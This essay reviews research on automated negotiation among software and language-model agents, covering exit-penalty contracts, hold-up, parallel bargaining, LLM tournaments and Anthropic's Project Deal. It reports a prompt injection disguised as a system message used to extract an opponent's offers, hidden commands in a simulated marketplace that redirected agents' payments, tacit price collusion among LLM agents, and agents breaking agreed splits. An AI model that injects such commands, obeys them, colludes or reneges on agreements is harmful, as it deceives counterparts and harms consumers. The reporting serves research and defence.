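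Agents may also be able to leave bad partners. Sen, Crawford and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of parity, sympathy and reciprocity in increasing social welfare*, simulated a network in which agents repeatedly played simple games with their neighbours and, after 100 rounds, could drop some neighbours and connect to others. Some agents valued only their own payoff, while others also valued their partner's payoff, equality or returning favours. Pure selfishness was self-defeating, and giving weight to the partner's payoff often raised both the agent's own payoff and the group's. Caring about equality rarely helped. Being able to change partners was essential because it let vulnerable agents escape exploitation and find each other.

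In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating agents got 5 each, while an agent that betrayed a cooperator got 5.1 and the cooperator lost 5.1. An agent therefore gained only 0.1, or 2%, by betraying a cooperator. In the video job, a provider agent that lies about its cost can raise its gain from $25 to $47.50, so the threat of losing a customer would have to be much stronger to keep it honest.

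## What changes when a task needs several providers?

A company that wants a single video can walk away from a provider that asks too much and lose nothing. But it would lose money by walking away after it has bought part of a job from one firm and still needs the rest from another. Suppose the company wants to release a film abroad and needs one firm to process the video and another to record a translated soundtrack. The two parts are worth $200 together and nothing apart, and the consumer agent has already signed the processing contract at $90.

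If that contract is binding, the company owes $90 whatever happens next. Without a soundtrack it loses all of that money, so it would pay up to $200 for one. A translation firm that knows this can ask for $199. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

If the company can leave the processing contract for $20, failing to get a soundtrack costs it only $20. Its limit for the soundtrack falls to $130, because 200 − 90 − 130 = −20. In general:

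limit for the missing part = value of the whole − price of the signed part + cost of leaving its contract

The table shows what happens if the soundtrack costs the translation firm $50 to make and the agents evenly split the gain from adding it.

| Processing contract | Consumer's limit for the soundtrack | Agreed price | Consumer's final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | $200 | $125 | −$15 |
| $20 to leave | $130 | $90 | $20 |
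| Free to leave | $110 | $80 | $30 |

A consumer agent that foresees the $125 price will pay at most $75 for processing under a binding contract. If the work costs the video firm $80, the two don't sign, and the three companies lose a combined surplus of $70. With the $20 cancellation penalty, the two can sign at $90, and all three companies gain.

### Contracts with an exit price

Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed leveled commitment contracts, which set a penalty for each party and let either one leave by paying its penalty to the other. The usual alternative is a contingency contract, which lists future events and says what happens in each. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001), Sandholm and Lesser consider contingency contracts often impractical. Under a leveled commitment contract, the parties don't have to list future events or prove why they are leaving.

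Exit penalties also give each side a reason to wait for the other to leave. Suppose the video firm has agreed to a job for $100, with a $20 penalty on both sides, and another customer offers it $125 for the same work. If it leaves, it keeps $105. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the consumer is about to find a much cheaper firm and leave first. The video firm would then get both the $125 job and the $20 penalty, so waiting is worth 0.25 × $145 + 0.75 × $100 = $111.25. It therefore stays, even if the consumer could have hired someone else for $90, in which case an exit would have left the two of them $35 better off in total.

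An (2010), in *Automated Negotiation for Complex Multi-Agent Resource Allocation*, gives the provider's threshold when it must decide first. Here c is the chance that the consumer will leave:

lowest outside offer worth leaving for = price + penalty × (1 + c) ÷ (1 − c)

In the example this is $133, whereas a provider that ignored the consumer's plans would leave for anything above $120.

These contracts remain useful despite the waiting. Sandholm and Lesser (2002) show in *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* that the contracts raise the expected payoffs of all parties even when everyone behaves strategically. The contracts can also make a deal worthwhile for both sides when no binding contract would, a result Sandholm and Lesser had reached earlier in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*. Sandholm and Zhou (1999) found in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*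 that the order in which parties announce an exit does not affect expected social welfare if they choose the best price and penalties for each order, though this holds only for risk-neutral parties.

Low penalties make other kinds of misuse possible. A consumer agent can sign with five firms, keep the best contract and leave the other four with idle servers. A provider agent can overbook, as it could under FIPA's rules. Exit rights can also bring back the hold-up problem, because a provider can threaten to leave after signing. Suppose the company is bound to pay $90 for the soundtrack, and the video firm can leave by paying $20. The company would lose $70 if the video firm left, so the firm could threaten to leave unless it gets a higher price. The company would lose nothing if it could also leave the soundtrack contract for $20, so an agent that buys linked parts should try to get similar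 exit terms in each contract.

Someone also has to choose the penalty. In simulations of 10,000 randomly generated pairs, An had one agent make a single offer that named both a price and a penalty. He compared these negotiated penalties with fixed penalties of 0, 10, 20 and 40 and with penalties of 10%, 30% and 50% of the price. The negotiated penalties gave a much higher combined gain, close to the maximum. Although the agent making the offer cared only about its own gain, it had reason to maximize the total, as in Rubinstein's model. A high fixed penalty did just as well when neither party could ever have a good reason to leave.

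### Bargaining with many firms at once

A consumer agent can reduce the translation firm's power by negotiating with its rivals at the same time. Nguyen's 2005 thesis, *A heuristic model for concurrent bilateral negotiations in incomplete information settings*, describes a buyer that negotiates separately with each seller and uses a coordinator to connect the negotiations. When one negotiation produces a deal, the coordinator tells the others to accept only a better one. The coordinator also tracks how quickly each seller concedes, and the buyer holds firm against those that concede easily.

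In Nguyen's simulations, between 5 and 30 sellers used randomly chosen time-dependent and imitative tactics, and each seller had its own deadline. Averaged over 1,000 or 2,000 runs, a buyer that negotiated with the sellers in parallel got only 1.5% to 2.5% more utility than one that approached them one by one. The gain was small partly because the one-by-one buyer also used its best deal so far as the minimum it would accept from the next seller.

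The main benefit of negotiating in parallel was saving time. Ten 15-minute negotiations take two and a half hours in sequence but 15 minutes if they run at once, which matters to a company that needs its soundtrack the same day.

Nguyen also compared the model with simpler parallel buyers. Its utility was 6% to 8% higher than that of the best of them, which passed on news of each deal but never changed its tactics. A buyer with perfect information would have achieved a higher utility than the model, at 0.76 against 0.56 with five sellers and 0.81 against 0.70 with 30. The model did best when it classified the sellers about a third of the way to the deadline. By then the buyer had seen enough offers to judge them and still had time to act on the result.

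This first version favored the buyer, which could accept several deals and drop all but one without penalty, while sellers were bound by theirs. Nguyen then let both sides leave a deal for a penalty that rose as the deadline approached, because a late exit gives the other side less time to find a replacement. When sellers received a very good outside offer after signing, some never left the deal, some left half the time and others always left.

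Raising the penalty for breaking a deal from 5% to 100% of the deal's value hurt the buyer in every case. With sellers that always took the better offer, the share of successful negotiations fell from 97% to 84%, and the buyer's utility fell from 0.61 to 0.46. High penalties were meant to make deals secure, but they also locked the buyer into poor early deals. If the seller then left anyway, the buyer had little time to replace it. The buyer's utility fell further with perfectly loyal sellers, from 0.63 to 0.40, because those sellers never paid the buyer a penalty. These figures cover only the buyer, so they don't show which penalty would be best for both sides.

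The buyer could also wait for better offers before signing. It made the most deals when it accepted any offer worth at least about half of the best offer it expected next. A buyer that accepted every offer signed too early, and a stricter one often ended without a deal.

### Exit penalties in a cloud market

Nguyen's buyer needed only one deal, but An's simulations cover buyers that need several resources at once and cannot use a partial set. When supply was about 50–70% of demand, one type of buyer that did not coordinate its negotiations often ended with negative utility because it got only some of its resources and had to pay either for those resources or to leave their contracts. Buyers did better with a strategy that set each resource's deadline according to its scarcity and limited the number of tentative deals held for each.

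An then designed a market around penalties for leaving a deal. It was modelled on GENI, a US project to build a shared network for testing new internet technology. Between 5 and 20 sellers offered computing resources, and buyers arrived over time with jobs that needed two to six types of resource for the same period. A buyer proposed a price, a penalty and a time slot. If the seller accepted, the buyer could still confirm or cancel for free, so it could approach several sellers without having to buy from all of them. After confirmation, either side had to pay a penalty to leave, and neither could leave once the job's start time had passed.

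Each buyer tried to hold two complete sets of contracts. One was usually a contract with a single seller for everything. If its price was good, the buyer set a high penalty to discourage the seller from leaving. The other set combined parts from different sellers, with penalties of about 5% of the price. If one set fell through, the buyer used the other. If both survived, the buyer dropped one before the job began. Buyers did no better with one or three sets than with two.

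An compared this market with an auction in which sellers bid for each arriving job and with fixed prices of the kind Amazon charged for its servers. Negotiation produced about 13% more social welfare, counting both buyers and sellers, than any alternative. An's main explanation is that an early, low-value job can occupy servers that a later, more valuable job needs. With exit penalties, the seller can pay the first customer to leave and then serve the second.

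The 13% advantage can't be attributed to exit penalties alone, since An found that adding fixed penalties to the auction raised its welfare by at most 3.5%. The negotiating agents also knew each resource's cost and the balance of supply and demand. Their advantage shrank to 10% when they had to estimate that balance, and their welfare fell by 6% when they underestimated costs by more than half. When resources were plentiful, up to 10% fewer buyers completed their jobs under negotiation than under some of the alternatives.

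### Booking early, late or twice

A consumer with a long chain of tasks must also decide when to sign a contract for each one. Booking early secures a time slot, but if an earlier task fails, the consumer may miss the slot and lose its deposit. Booking late avoids this risk, but the good providers may already be busy.

Stein, Jennings and Payne, in *Flexible Service Provisioning with Advance Agreements*, designed a consumer agent that decides separately for each task whether to book a provider well ahead or wait until the task is ready to start. For each task it also plans what to do if no provider is available, if the previous task runs late or if the provider fails. It can hire several providers for the same unreliable task, and it revises the plan as results come in.

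Hiring two providers for each task can greatly raise the chance that a long chain of tasks succeeds. If each of eight tasks has a 20% chance of failure, all eight succeed only 17% of the time. With two independent providers for each task, the chance rises to 72%. The second provider isn't always worth the cost, though. If a translation firm fails one time in five, hiring a second raises the chance of getting a soundtrack from 80% to 96%. On a film worth $200, with the processing already paid for, that increase is worth $32, so the company should hire the second firm only if it charges less than that.

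Stein and colleagues tested their agent on chains of eight tasks with a reward of up to 2,000, which shrank if the work finished late. One rival booked each task only when it was ready. Another booked every task at the start and gave up after a failure, while a third also booked every task at the start but rebooked after a failure. The table shows average profits over the full range of conditions in each experiment.

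| Experiment | Flexible agent | Books when ready | Books all, rebooks failures | Books all once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing providers keep the money | 612 | 212 | 184 | 174 |
| Failing providers give refunds | 901 | 474 | 336 | 201 |
| Early or late booking gets better terms | 954 | 516 | 428 | 110 |

When no provider failed, the flexible agent did no better than the agents that booked everything at the start. Its advantage came from handling failures. With refunds and a failure rate of 60%, it finished 96% of its jobs and earned 931 on average, while the best rival finished 19% and earned 34. Stein and colleagues describe the difference in earnings as a 27-fold improvement, but the ratio is so large mainly because the rival earned so little.

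The flexible agent booked an average of 47 time steps ahead when the market strongly rewarded early booking, and six when it rewarded late booking. In the two markets that favoured early booking most, it did worse than the agents that booked everything at the start, because it left some tasks until later and sometimes missed the deadline. It also made a small loss when 70% of providers took the money and did nothing, because it slightly overestimated its chance of finishing.

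The agent in these tests knew each provider's true chance of failure, which a real consumer would have to estimate from experience. The tests also assumed that failures were independent. Two translation firms that rent the same cloud servers may well fail together, and then hiring both gives little protection. In *Flexible Service Provisioning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Stein (2008) reports that the approach reached at least 87% of the best possible result in cases small enough to compute it.

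### One limit for the whole job

A company often cares about the total time and price rather than the terms of each part. Suppose it wants a processed video and a translated soundtrack within 24 hours for at most $200. Video firms compete with one another for the processing, and translation firms compete for the soundtrack. A video firm and a translation firm don't compete with each other, because neither gets paid unless their combined offers meet both limits.

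The consumer agent could split the money and time equally between the two parts, but this might exclude the best combination. A translation firm that needs 16 hours and charges $80 fits well with a video firm that needs six hours and charges $115, although the translation firm exceeds its time limit and the video firm exceeds its budget.

The agent can instead have the firms adjust their offers to fit together. In each round, it picks the most promising offer for each part of the task. For each part, it then works out how much money and time remain after the offers chosen for the other parts, and sends that remainder to every firm bidding for the part. Each firm replies with a trade-off of the kind Faratin and colleagues proposed, moving as close to the remainder as it can without losing utility.

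Suppose the leading offers are $120 and 10 hours for the video and $90 and 12 hours for the soundtrack. Together they cost $210 and take 22 hours, which is $10 over budget with two hours to spare. The consumer agent tells the video firms that $110 and 12 hours remain for their part. If the leading video firm would be equally happy with $108 for a 12-hour job, it switches to that, and the total becomes $198 and 24 hours without either firm revealing its costs.

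The consumer agent does better to keep all the firms in the talks than to continue only with the early leaders. A video firm that looked expensive at first may be able to trade speed for price in a way that suits the chosen translation firm, while the early leader cannot. An agent that has already dismissed that firm may miss the only combination that fits.

The method's drawback for the consumer is that the total tends to approach the limits, because firms aim for the remainder. If the company sets its budget at the full $200 that the film is worth to it, it will gain almost nothing. It should start with a lower budget and raise it only if no combination fits.

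### When rivals stop competing

All of these methods rely on providers competing with each other. If two video firms could each do the 6-hour job for $80, competition should push the price towards $80. If their agents instead cooperate with each other by both holding out for $125, the consumer keeps only $5 of the $50 surplus.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested whether language models would cooperate in this way, starting with buyers. Agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed amount of network capacity, and each got a share proportional to its bid. In a game with two bidders who each value the whole capacity at 2, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Each then gets half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but keep 0.9.

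The agents had separate sessions and could communicate only through their bids. When Yao and colleagues told them to maximise their profit in the current round, they bid at the equilibrium. In another version, agents played ten rounds, and the researchers told them in the prompt that lowering bids together would keep everyone's share the same and cut costs. The researchers also advised them to signal with a low bid, match a low bid from the other side and punish exploitation. These agents lowered their bids and ended close to the highest combined payoff.

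The prompt had largely described the strategy, so this experiment shows that the models can coordinate without talking but gives little evidence of whether they would think of the strategy themselves. Yao and colleagues measure social welfare as the sum of the bidders' payoffs and leave out the seller's revenue. The next table includes it.

| | Both bid 0.5 | Both bid 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders' combined gain | 1.0 | 1.8 |
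| Seller's revenue | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The bidders' whole gain of 0.8 is a transfer from the seller, so the three parties together gain nothing, although the paper counts it as an improvement in social welfare.

The study's other game is closer to price collusion among sellers. Two agents each chose a quantity and earned that quantity multiplied by the difference between 15 and their total quantity. Two sellers with no costs would earn the same if the market price started at 15 and fell by 1 for every unit they offered. The agents began at the equilibrium of 5 units each and had cut this to 3.75 by the fifth round. For sellers, this would raise the price from 5 to 7.5 and their combined profit from 50 to 56.25, while their customers' gain would fall from 50 to about 28. Here the combined gain of sellers and customers would also shrink, because customers who would have paid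 more than it cost to serve them would go without.

Yao and colleagues cite Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) for the finding that language-model agents can drive prices above the competitive level. They also cite studies in which popular models behaved so inconsistently that their choices looked almost random. A consumer agent therefore can't assume either that AI sellers will collude or that they will compete.

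Cooperation broke down under several conditions that a buyer or a marketplace could try to create:

- **Hidden bids.** Agents in larger groups cooperated when they could see each other's individual choices, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. The total was all they needed to calculate their own payoffs, so they seem to have relied on comparing themselves with each other.
- **A known end.** In the quantity game, one agent raised its quantity from 3.75 to 4.5 in the ninth round of ten and to 5.25 in the last, when the other could no longer punish it.
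- **Unequal agents.** When one agent valued the good much more than the other, both went back to playing for themselves.

A consumer agent could collect sealed offers from the video firms and buy a large job in one deal instead of many small ones. Sealed offers put less pressure on firms than open bidding does, since a firm that can't see a rival's lower price has less reason to beat it.

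## How do agents built on language models bargain?

The agents in most earlier experiments followed formulas, so an owner who wanted a tougher agent changed a number, such as the b that sets the shape of a concession curve. An agent built on a language model takes its instructions from a prompt written in ordinary words. The company that needs the video might write, "Get 6-hour delivery for no more than $130, and drive a hard bargain." The model then chooses the offers and writes the messages that go with them. The $130 limit is exact, but "drive a hard bargain" could mean a low first offer, small concessions, a curt tone or a readiness to walk away.

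### Warm agents and ruthless ones

In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their colleagues at MIT held a competition for people who write such prompts. Entrants from more than 40 countries practised on the sale of a used lamp before submitting an agent (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). The agents then negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in a round-robin tournament. OpenAI provided access to its models. In total, the tournament had 182,812 negotiations between the agents of 286 prompt writers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*).

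Agents instructed to be warm and empathetic generally did better than cold or ruthless ones. They kept the other side talking and so closed more deals. Dominance helped agents claim value for themselves. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they closed a deal, but more of their negotiations ended without one.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents with contrasting instructions. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" combined a warm manner with a self-interested objective. It was told to build rapport above everything else, and then to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It closed deals, claimed value and left a good impression.

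Suppose a ruthless consumer agent gains $35 whenever it buys the 6-hour job but closes only 60% of its negotiations, while a warm one gains $25 and closes 95%. The ruthless agent averages $21 per negotiation and the warm one $23.75. The ruthless agent would average more if it closed at least 68%. Boulware agents faced the same trade-off between gain per deal and number of deals in the 1998 tournament.

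The competition probably overstates the value of warmth to an owner who cares only about money. The researchers also scored the impression each agent made on its counterpart, which favors warm agents. Entrants chose their agents' styles, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written more careful ones. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. For example, a company that needs its video tonight and knows only one firm will keep talking to a rude provider agent.

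Some entrants did well with methods that had little to do with manner. The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned step by step before each negotiation about its goals, the importance of each issue and when to walk away. Another strong entrant, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, in which one party puts commands into text that another party's model will read. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its opening, middle and final offers and promising that the sender would not see the answers. A provider agent that complied would reveal the $80 cost that its strategy depends on hiding.

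### Instructions and model strength in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a test in which agents traded real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude, its language model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. One participant wanted an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another didn't want to come across to colleagues as a haggler. The agents then traded in a Slack channel with no set negotiation protocol and could not consult their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to swap the goods.

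Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for an aggressive agent. Items from sellers who had asked for one were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their items that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and almost all of the $6 gap disappeared once Anthropic took this into account. Buyers who had asked for an aggressive agent paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be due to chance.

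The choice of model made a clearer difference. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the median price was only $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent sold it in another version. Participants also completed about two more deals when they had an Opus agent.

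These estimates could be too high because the agents chose which deals to pursue, so Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as haggled better, though their owners benefited either way. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), which covers an earlier study of consumer markets, also reports very large differences in skill between AI agents.

The participants with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred their Haiku results. A company buying a video would also have trouble noticing a worse deal. It never learns that the job cost the provider $80, so a price of $115 may look as fair as $95.

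### Why the two studies disagree

The instructions in the two studies were very different. Entrants in the competition wrote whole strategies, tested them and tried to win. A participant in Project Deal might add one sentence about haggling to a short interview and never see how the agent used it. Claude could follow instructions about manner. When one employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy, it role-played wiping away tears and tipping its hat while it haggled for the folding bike, but it still agreed to split the difference.

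Project Deal was also much smaller, with 782 transactions across its four markets, so a moderate effect could be hard to distinguish from chance. Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell an item than a Haiku seller, and that aggressive instructions raised the likelihood of a sale by 5.2 points. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that toughness has no effect. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's characteristics and prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

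A third difference is between the tone of an offer and its size. Aggressive sellers in Project Deal got more money mostly because they asked for higher prices. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, compared people, language models and customised Bayesian agents, which update their estimates of the other players. The Bayesian agents won the most surplus by making aggressive proposals, even though the other players often rejected them. A consumer agent may therefore do well to open at $85 for 6-hour delivery, but these studies give no evidence that it should be rude.

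### How much of the surplus the models find

Nobody knows what the employees' bikes and paintings were worth to them, so the prices can't show whether a deal was the best one available. Liang and Xu, at the University of Connecticut, used a game with known figures. A seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and a shop can sell it for $60. The shop's agent knows whether demand will be about 80 units or about 40, while the seller's agent knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds and can add a message to each offer. The quantity determines the total surplus, as delivery time does in the video job, and the payment divides it.

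The next table covers the 2,160 negotiations, out of 9,840 in the study, in which each of nine models negotiated against a copy of itself. A loss-making contract is one that leaves at least one side with an expected loss.

| Models | Deals reached | Share of possible surplus | Average rounds | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
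| GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 95.4% | 2.98 | 6.5% |

Most of the missing 4.6% came from deals with a poorly chosen quantity, about a quarter from failed negotiations, and about an eighth from loss-making contracts.

The models bargained for more than twice the 1.25 rounds that theory predicts on average. In equilibrium, a buyer that opens proposes the right quantity and the seller accepts. A seller that opens makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and a buyer with low demand reveals this by making a counter-offer in the second round. The models' buyers opened close to the predicted quantities, with about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low. Their sellers opened with about 60 units, the average of the two demand levels,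 and then had to bargain towards the right quantity.

Liang and Xu discounted the surplus for this delay, using patience figures like those in Rubinstein's model. The models lost 21% to 34% of the possible surplus to delay, depending on the figures, and their ranking changed. Qwen3-Max, the slowest model, kept only 50.8%, while the older Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 79.3%.

These losses depend on the assumption that each round is expensive, and Liang and Xu describe the calculation as a stress test. Two models can exchange offers in seconds, so the video company would lose almost nothing by waiting for a third round unless a manager had to approve each offer.

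The loss-making contracts are a more practical problem, but two models signed most of them. GPT-4o-mini signed one in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. They were the only models tested that could not reason through a problem before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third model in the oldest group, could reason first and signed a loss-making contract in 2.9% of its negotiations.

All the agents had instructions to refuse loss-making contracts. In 109 of the 138 cases with a loss, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, and in the other 29 the seller accepted less than its cost. The buyer's calculation is harder because its revenue depends on uncertain demand. An ordinary program can check the calculation before the agent signs. In the video job, the program would only need to compare the price with $100 or $130, depending on the delivery time.

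AI companies have since released stronger models than any in the table. Liang and Xu expect the general patterns to last, such as high surplus with slow agreement, but not the exact scores or rankings.

When nearly every negotiation ends in a deal, the deal rate reveals little about skill. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents, including the leading companies' strongest models, on the same 1,800 price negotiations. Each agent faced a simulated opponent instead of a second language model. The researchers knew the opponent's reservation value, urgency and attitude, but the agent didn't. The strongest models almost always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much surplus they won.

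The main score is the deal rate multiplied by the average share of the surplus the agent wins in each deal. A consumer agent that always buys the 6-hour job at $120 gains $10 of the $50 surplus each time and scores 20%. One that pays $95 but closes only 80% of its negotiations scores 56%. In some negotiations no price suited both sides, and the agent's task was to leave without a deal.

Zhang and colleagues also designed a test to find out why an agent falls short. They repeat a negotiation after giving the agent the exact probability of each type of opponent, then repeat it again after telling the agent its opponent's actual type. If the probabilities help, the agent had been drawing poor conclusions from the opponent's offers. If it still does badly when it knows the opponent's type, it is using that information poorly. A provider agent that learned the consumer's $130 limit and still asked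 for only $90 would have the second problem.

*PieArena*, another recent benchmark, takes its scenarios from negotiation courses for business students and has language models negotiate with themselves, each other and people. The agents its researchers built outperformed trained MBA students from Yale.

### Who gets the surplus

When each model played itself, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. With Qwen3-Max, the buyer took 91%. Since it played both sides, Qwen3-Max could be an excellent buyer or a poor seller. Liang and Xu settled the question by pairing the three companies' strongest models with each other. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus in these pairings.

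| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was a weak seller against every buyer, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro conceded much less when selling. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max did at least as well as the other two against each seller. If these shares held in the video job, a Gemini-3-Pro consumer agent would pay a Qwen3-Max provider agent $90.50 for 6-hour delivery, and a GPT-5.2 consumer agent would pay a Gemini-3-Pro provider agent $108.50.

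A company that chose Qwen3-Max as its sales agent only because it scored well on joint surplus against itself could lose a lot of money. Liang and Xu read the models' reasoning for clues about why they bargained differently. Gemini-3-Pro often claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offer. GPT-5.2 tended to reason about fair splits, while Qwen3-Max, when selling, usually responded with its cost plus a small margin. They could not tell whether training data, safety training or something else caused these patterns.

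Among models from the same company, the stronger model did better as both buyer and seller, as in Project Deal. GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. As the seller, GPT-5.2 earned an average profit of $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini, partly because GPT-5.2 held out longer.

Patience had a larger effect than either the choice of company or the strength of the model. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was. The more patient side got more, but patience changed the split less than theory predicts. When the buyer's patience was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, the buyer got 40% instead of the predicted 13%. With the figures reversed, the buyer got 71% instead of 91%.

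Liang and Xu found that the model's strength and the conditions they set together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. They credit patience with 90% of that explained variation, but a company can't predict the outcome of an individual deal from the patience figures.

An owner can also give an agent a patience figure that differs from the owner's own. Liang and Xu tested whether this raises earnings, with the other side's patience fixed at 0.9. When the owner's real patience was 0.9, sellers using any of the nine models earned the most on average with the true figure. As buyers, five of the nine models earned more with a lower figure, usually 0.7, and GPT-5-mini earned $234 more on average. An agent told that delay shrinks its gains faster probably settles sooner and wastes less of the surplus. When the owner's real patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned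 more as sellers if the prompt raised the figure to 0.9.

These gains are likely to be smaller in practice. The researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which favours settings that did well by chance. Each agent also knew the other's patience figure, whereas a real provider agent wouldn't know what the consumer had written in their own agent's prompt. An owner who wants to use this method would have to test it with their agent's model and role.

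### What free messages add

Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment without messages, so the agents could only exchange numbers, accept or reject. The share of the surplus that the agents captured fell slightly, from 95.4% to 92.8%. The split changed more for some models. For example, the buyers' share rose from 42% to 51% with GPT-5-mini, while the split shifted towards sellers with the two newer Gemini models.

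Talk mattered far more in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), a Stanford study of a game played by agents built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Two agents share a limited supply of materials such as wood and stone. Each has private projects that need different mixtures and earn different rewards. Each agent can send up to five messages before both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, neither agent earns anything.

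The researchers varied how much the agents' goals conflicted. Suppose each agent could earn 100 if it had all the materials to itself. Together, the two could earn at most 100 in the most competitive scenarios and 200 in the most compatible ones. The table shows how much of the highest possible joint reward the agents obtained.

| Best joint reward, if each could earn 100 alone | No messages | With messages |
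|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 160 | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 200 | 56.8% | 87.2% |

The agents ordered too much in 78% of the most competitive rounds without messages and in about 30% with them. This differs from Liang and Xu's result because the two games have different rules. In Liang and Xu's game, no contract exists until one agent accepts the other's offer, so the two sides can reach a deal through numerical offers alone. In the materials game, the agents can coordinate their orders only through messages.

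Each model could find the best joint plan by itself when it had all the information, but pairs of models often missed it. They sometimes split a material equally although their projects needed different amounts, or kept a plan that had worked but they could have improved. They also broke agreements. In some cases, one agent proposed a split, the other accepted it, and the first then ordered more than agreed because it had noticed a more valuable project.

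Yao, Zou and Hawkins tested whether hidden information caused these failures by showing Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each other's projects before they talked. The pair's efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, and wasteful equal splits almost disappeared. But the pair repeated poor plans 47% of the time, up from 23%, and broke agreements almost as often as before.

A binding contract would deal with the broken agreements. If the consumer and provider agents agree in conversation on 6-hour delivery at $105 and the provider agent then sends a contract for 24 hours, the consumer agent can refuse to sign. It must first compare the contract with the conversation, and these experiments give some reason to doubt that a model will always do so. A separate program could make the comparison. Binding offers also helped the self-interested neural networks that divided peppers, cherries and strawberries.

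### The first offer in a marketplace

In a market, a consumer agent must also find the right provider. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents built on language models. The customers wanted a meal or a home repair with particular features, such as outdoor seating at the restaurant. Their agents searched for businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid. A purchase missing even one required item or feature was worth nothing to the customer.

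Researchers measured consumer welfare, the customers' total value minus what they paid, so a lower price counted as a gain even though the business lost the same amount. When the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower with an ordinary search, in which the agents wrote their own queries. Even then, the larger commercial models, which also included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than an agent that picked the cheapest business without checking its features.

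When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them but still did no better with a longer list. The textbook result that hidden costs matter less with more sellers assumes that buyers can handle the extra offers.

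Dishonest businesses could exploit some of the agents. The researchers gave each dishonest business fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about rivals, and hidden commands telling agents to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. Hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

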